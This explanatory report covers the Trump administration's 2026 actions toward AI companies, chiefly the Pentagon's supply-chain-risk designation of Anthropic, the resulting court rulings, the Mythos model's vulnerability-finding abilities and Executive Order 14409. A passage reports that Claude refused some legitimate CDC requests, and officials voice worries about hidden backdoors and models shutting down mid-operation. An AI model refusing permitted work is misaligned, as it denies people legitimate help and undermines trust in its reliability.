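# The Trump Administration's Scrutiny of the AI Industry in 2026

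## Background: from a hands-off policy to the Gizmodo report of June 2026

President Donald Trump's administration came into office promising to leave the artificial intelligence industry alone, but in 2026 it began to decide who could use some of the industry's most advanced products. Several agencies, using different legal powers, took actions that affected both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Wright (2026) described these actions together in *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, published on 26 June by the technology news site Gizmodo. The summary under the headline read that the administration "suddenly has its eye on the AI industry".

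A delay at OpenAI prompted the Gizmodo report. At the government's request, the company had postponed the general release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, and agreed to let officials approve the first customers. Wright connected the delay with three earlier events. In the first half of June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led Anthropic to take its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. On 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to give the government early access to new models. Some months before that, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons.

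The administration justified all of this on national security grounds. Wright suspected that the action against Anthropic had little to do with safety and much to do with the quarrel at the Pentagon, but the argument rests on the order of events and the company's bad standing with the government. For the OpenAI delay, Wright relied on other outlets, including Axios, whose one anonymous source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. The article therefore gives a fair account of what had happened by late June but only weak evidence of the reasons.

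### The policy of 2025

Trump's first step on AI was to revoke Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration. The order, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, had directed the Commerce Department to require developers of very large models to report on their training plans, their safety tests and their protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (Federal Register, 2023). The tests included measuring how well a model could find software flaws and help exploit them. Companies did not need permission under the order to release a model.

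Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In it, the administration promised to free the private sector from "bureaucratic red tape" and described the decision whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer" (text annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Noteworthy*, 2025). The plan also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, the job of working with the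 companies to evaluate frontier models, the most capable at a given time, for national security risks such as cyberattacks.

The fourth document dealt with the states, several of which had passed their own AI laws. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department had to list those laws, and states that kept them could lose part of their federal broadband money.

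The policy can fairly be called "hands-off" only in its treatment of AI companies. It was quite forceful towards the states, and it still allowed the government to test companies' models by agreement. It did not provide for officials to tell a developer which customers could have a finished model.

### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks of use, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase,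 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone else had a comparable tool.

This skill helps both defenders and attackers, because both start by looking for flaws. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. A criminal who had run the same search first could have used the flaw to knock those machines off the network. The outcome depends on who learns of a flaw first and how quickly the fix reaches the machines.

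A developer also cannot easily build a model that is good at repairing software flaws but not at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, that the company did not train it specifically for this work. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. If they are right, any company that builds a sufficiently good programming model should expect it to have similar abilities, even if the company doesn't want a hacking tool. The problem would then affect the whole industry, and it is unsurprising that GPT-5.6 was described as "Mythos-like" less than three months later.

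Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the most in the long run, as they did from earlier automated bug-finding tools. They are less confident about the transition, when attackers could have the advantage if AI companies are careless about how they release such models. Their best argument for holding Mythos back is that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed at the time of the announcement.

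Anthropic was describing its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute ran separate tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier frontier models, at a time when such abilities were already improving fast. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a prepared system. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, taking over the whole network in three out of ten attempts. The simulation had no active security staff or monitoring, so the result supports Anthropic's account for weakly defended networks but doesn't show whether Mythos could take over well-defended ones.

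Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it did not release the model's weights. Customers send their requests to the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic can choose its customers, screen their requests, or turn the model off. A government that wants to control a model can try to influence the same decisions. Safeguards do the screening by detecting and blocking dangerous requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

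A request to find the flaws in a program reads much the same whoever types it, which makes it hard for safeguards to block only malicious requests. Anthropic therefore also checks who the user is. In October 2026 it expanded a verification programme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer requests blocked.

### A reversal, or something narrower

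The trade publication CIO Dive reported that Mythos "upended" the White House's thinking about AI and forced it to consider a role for government in judging the technology's risks. Wright thought concern about Mythos was probably part of the reason for the June executive order. Democrats in Congress quickly pointed out that Trump's team had earlier rejected some of what the new order contained. The record supports them on one point, since the requirement Trump cancelled in January 2025 covered tests of a model's ability to find software flaws.

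Observers disagree about how much the June order changed federal policy. CIO Dive called it a "striking about-face", and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also presents it as a shift from the hands-off approach. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order broadly continues existing federal practice, which relies on voluntary testing and partnerships with industry.

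The order's text better supports the research service's reading. The break with 2025 came instead from what Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes as case-by-case interventions, aimed at single companies and made with few published standards. The Commerce letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI are examples, and neither fits easily with the earlier policy of leaving release decisions to the developer.

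### The offices and the officials

Six parts of the federal government appear repeatedly in these events.

- The Commerce Department promotes American business and also restricts some of its exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, and CAISI, mentioned above, tests AI models under voluntary agreements.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
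- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates federal policy on cybersecurity.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on science and technology.
- The Pentagon buys AI systems for the armed forces and can exclude suppliers that it considers a danger to national security.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

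Five officials matter most.

- Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the June letter to Anthropic.
- Sean Cairncross is the National Cyber Director.
- Michael Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy.
- Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- David Sacks was the White House "AI and Crypto Czar" when Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) appeared. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, already gave the title as a former one in early June, though CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI in September.

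### The main events of 2026

- Early 2026: the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on early government access to new models.
- June: the Commerce Department's letter leads Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.
- 25 June: news outlets report that OpenAI will stagger the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 26 June: the Commerce Department lets some companies and agencies use Mythos again, as Zimmermann reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026).
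- By late June: politicians are discussing a public stake in AI companies.
- 1 August: the deadline in Executive Order 14409 for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models.
- 4 October: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Duster reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).
- Also in 2026: the FTC opens an investigation.

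## The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over two restrictions in a contract. By early March 2026, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California and losing in Washington. The Pentagon has meanwhile replaced Anthropic's models.

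### Before the dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, apparently with few complaints. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into its operations. Anthropic in turn loosened its usual terms to let military users have Claude analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. It did not let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that attack without a human decision.

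Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these two limits.

Anthropic got on less well with the White House. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order. The company had also lobbied against a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and had hired several former Biden officials. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, counted Anthropic among the "doomers" who wanted overly strict rules. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated AI's dangers to get rules that favoured itself. Amodei published a rebuttal and in December met administration officials to repair the relationship. The quarrel shows that parts of the administration already saw Anthropic as a political opponent, but it is poor evidence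 of why Hegseth acted, because Sacks did not make the Pentagon's decision.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" of the model. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

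Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out until new laws were passed. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people.

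The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed about who should decide whether to allow such uses, rather than about any planned operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic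 was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others that relied on it would have six months to do so. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post of his own, directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

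The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The two sides never signed it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

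### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, shortly before the United States went to war with Iran. The agreement reportedly left out the constraints that Anthropic had sought and included a "safety layer" instead. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that soon leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it as "straight up lies". Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just won over a large customer, so the memo is better evidence of how bitter the split was than of what the safety layer could do.

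The deal also showed that the Pentagon had an alternative to Anthropic. An ordinary customer would have switched suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Hegseth went further and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### What the government barred

Trump and Hegseth took four separate measures, which differed greatly in their reach.

| Measure | Whom it bound | Legal basis | Result in court |
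| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | No statute cited | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors, 27 February | Any company doing business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| First designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its suppliers, in purchases for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful |
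| Second designation, 3 March | The Pentagon, and its contractors in their Pentagon work | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Congress passed what is now section 3252 after worrying in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The section covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, such as one that controls weapons or handles intelligence, or otherwise subvert it, for instance by maliciously adding unwanted functions. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered.

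Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers sabotage by any person, not only by an adversary. It also has its own process for court review, which gives a company 60 days to challenge an exclusion directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

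Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) both called the action against Anthropic unprecedented. The purpose of the older law, section 3252, largely explains why. Pentagon instructions of 2012 described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". When an American contractor misbehaves, the government normally suspends or debars it under rules that guarantee notice and a chance to respond. Lin wrote that section 3252 lacks those guarantees presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreigners without a constitutional right to them. If officials merely dislike a supplier's terms, they can let the contract lapse. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, which calls section 4713 "rarely used", notes that the Pentagon did not use the ordinary ways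 of winding down the relationship.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's argument begins with accountability. Elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, within limits set by Congress and the courts, and the Pentagon argues that a company that adds its own limits takes part of that decision without having been elected. Hegseth called this an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, made the point more carefully in the only outside brief to support the government. AFPI argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage.

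As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic meant this as a concession, but a commander under missile attack cannot wait for the company to answer a call.

Officials also worried that Claude might not follow instructions. In 2025 the model had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the refusals had shown that safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work. An Anthropic executive had also told a Pentagon software supplier of concerns about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

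Finally, nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers. Michael warned in the risk memo that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government argued that it could not take that chance while the country was at war. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche called an early court victory over Anthropic "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

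These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI from another company. The main question in the lawsuits was whether they also justified labeling Anthropic a security threat.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in northern California on 9 March (case 3:26-cv-01996). On 26 March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. It stopped the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation or cutting off federal work with the company, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. Lin found that Anthropic was likely to prove "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning government punishment for constitutionally protected speech. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

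Lin issued the final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect but argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go in using AI, which is a matter of great public concern.

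Much of the evidence about motive came from officials themselves. In his memo, Michael held Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the same two limits had applied for two years and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a security concern.

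The chronology supports the government more than Lin allowed. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and made it conditional on Anthropic's answer about the contract. That looks like hard bargaining, although Amodei had already published an essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject. But hard bargaining over a military contract cannot explain why the ban extended to agencies such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, or to contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for those broader measures than for the formal designation.

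The technical case for the designation largely collapsed during the lawsuit. Anthropic's witnesses explained that once the Pentagon has installed a model, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government offered no contrary evidence. On 17 March Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of a doctored update. Lin observed that many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that the government had no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic.

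The designation did not fit the statute either, because Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the Pentagon's records nor the letters to Congress discussed any alternatives. The rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. Lin also found that Anthropic's right to due process was violated, because the company saw the reasons for its designation only after it had sued.

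Lin was also struck by how the government behaved outside the courtroom. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. Officials who truly expected sabotage from Anthropic would have been unlikely to consider working with the company or to use its model.

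Anthropic lost one significant claim. Lin ruled that it had not shown that Trump exceeded the president's constitutional powers by issuing the directive.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit on the same day that it sued in California. It asked the court to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 8 April the court refused. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The order did not settle whether the designation was legal, but the court agreed to hear that question quickly.

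At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

The judges split the same way on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of a secretary's job. The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a danger in themselves. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, Reuters reported. The majority also rejected the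 claim of retaliation. In dissent, Henderson disagreed with the majority over whether Anthropic fitted the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

Anthropic had far more outside support. The Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. An industry association that had also backed Anthropic expressed concern after the ruling, as Jones (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*.

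### Why both rulings can stand

Hegseth had made two determinations under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under those laws to different courts. Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to follow a trial judge in California. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that, before the September ruling, the government's lawyers told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", so a defeat on one did not undo the other. The courts had also considered different questions in April. Lin had found that Anthropic would probably win, while the appeals judges had mainly asked who would suffer more from an interim order.

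From September, the differences between the two laws explained less of the courts' disagreement. The laws define the risk differently, so one court could uphold a designation under the 2018 Act while another found a parallel designation invalid under the older law. But both courts applied the same First Amendment to very similar facts, and Lin found retaliation where Katsas and Rao did not. Lin demanded evidence for the government's fears, while the majority in Washington was willing to defer to the secretary's judgement about a risk that had not yet materialised.

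The two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon but not the rest of the government. Contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere. Some may find it easier to give up Claude altogether, and *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by Blank Rome lawyers for Law360, advises them to consider doing so. Anthropic had told Lin that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government pointed to the company's growth in the spring, but Lin's injunction was protecting the company by then.

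### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, according to a BBC report of 5 October cited by the South Korean site iNews24 in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). On 11 September, officials expected to move all their classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Removal took longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude, including Maven, a platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have taken on more of the work. The Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued to Lin in the summer that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

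The litigation continues in both places. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

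The government appealed the March injunction in California, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the ruling in Washington. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's August judgment. It is unclear whether the government has filed a separate appeal.

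## The executive order on early government access to new models

In the spring of 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other officials were working out how the government could examine models like Mythos before they spread. They produced Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary early access for the government. Trump signed it on 2 June, twelve days after refusing to sign a nearly identical draft.

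### The draft that Trump declined to sign

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the May draft in full. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that can use a restricted model before the public, mainly to repair their own systems.

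The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May, then called it off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said the order might endanger the American lead over China.

Most accounts attribute the delay mainly to David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March but still advised Trump. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that Sacks had reviewed the draft that week and that officials believed he supported it. Sacks began to object on Wednesday night, and the next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. The reporters' sources also said the order was delayed because several chief executives could not come at such short notice.

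The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is weaker. Semafor reported that both had helped persuade the White House, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed their conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), Musk wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The accounts may differ only about the order of events on one morning, and the reports of lobbying rest on anonymous sources.

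Sacks told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow them down and help China. Sacks also feared that a later administration would make the reviews mandatory. That fear had some basis, because a week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked him.

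On his podcast that month, Sacks had also said that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. This argument is weaker because it relies on every company continuing to hold back. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos and that OpenAI was already sharing it under a looser programme than Anthropic's.

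Other companies objected mainly to the length of the review, and industry officials asked for 14 days instead of 90. A lab that took part would release its models later than one that did not. Capacity was also a problem, because several models could have been waiting for review at once. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. One industry source asked whether companies could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

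OpenAI supported the draft. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Anthropic had also indicated support. Some of Trump's allies wanted a much stricter order. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others asked him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favoured testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

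Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for signing. They argued that officials would seek access to these models with or without an order. Without one, officials would seek it privately, on terms that varied by case, and a serious AI-enabled attack would lead to hasty and excessive rules.

### How the draft became an order

Wiles revived the proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that their models were becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved a revised text on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it in private the next day.

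Lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two versions and finds only two notable changes, the cut from 90 days to 30 and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and reports that he also pushed for the clause on mandatory licensing. The May draft already contained that clause word for word, so he cannot have won it by stopping the signing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

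### Cyber defence and criminal enforcement

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise the defence of their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had the same deadline to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA also had to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate".

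Section 2 also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with AI companies and infrastructure operators free to join. Its members would coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and distribute the fixes. This addresses a backlog in repairs, which had fallen far behind the flaws that Mythos was finding.

The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry because CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, usually do this work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest the choice may reflect Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warns that federal systems holding so much sensitive information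 about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

Section 4 makes it a priority for the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It creates no new crimes and relies on existing laws, including those on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. It does not mention the companies that supply the AI.

### Early access to covered frontier models

Section 3 contains the part of the order that the industry had fought over. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

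The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting several other officials. The text is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, deciding which models pass it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that nobody outside the process could then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded independent research centres check the assessments. The tests could show adversaries what the NSA knows about attacking computers, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to predict whether its model will be covered.

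Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

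Many reports misstated when the 30 days fall. Fortune (2026) and WIRED both put them before a model's public release, but the order puts them before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The difference matters when a company releases a model in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a review tied to public release would never have begun. Under the order's wording, the government could have received the model before those organisations did.

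Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 gives officials the authority to create a mandatory licensing or advance approval system for new models. Sacks defended the signed order by writing that it "expressly forbids" such a system and so could not become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the executive order stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for licensing, but it does not stop them from relying on another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under the same section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

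### A worked example

Suppose an American lab plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November.

During the summer, the lab can ask the government whether the model is covered, but it does not have to. The order does not specify what happens if the lab does not ask, including whether the NSA director could designate the model anyway. It also gives the lab no way to appeal the government's decision.

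If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and software companies receive it. Under the May draft, access could have begun on 3 July. Thirty days is the maximum, and the lab could offer one week or refuse. The order does not specify whether officials would get a copy of the model or only send requests to it through the lab's service. It also does not specify whether the lab should switch off the model's safeguards for the tests.

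In September, the lab and the government can discuss which organisations should get access first. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and gives neither side final authority over the choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried about this part of the draft because officials who help choose the partners can favour some companies, and those left out may be less prepared for new attacks. The lab could avoid this problem by choosing its partners without the government.

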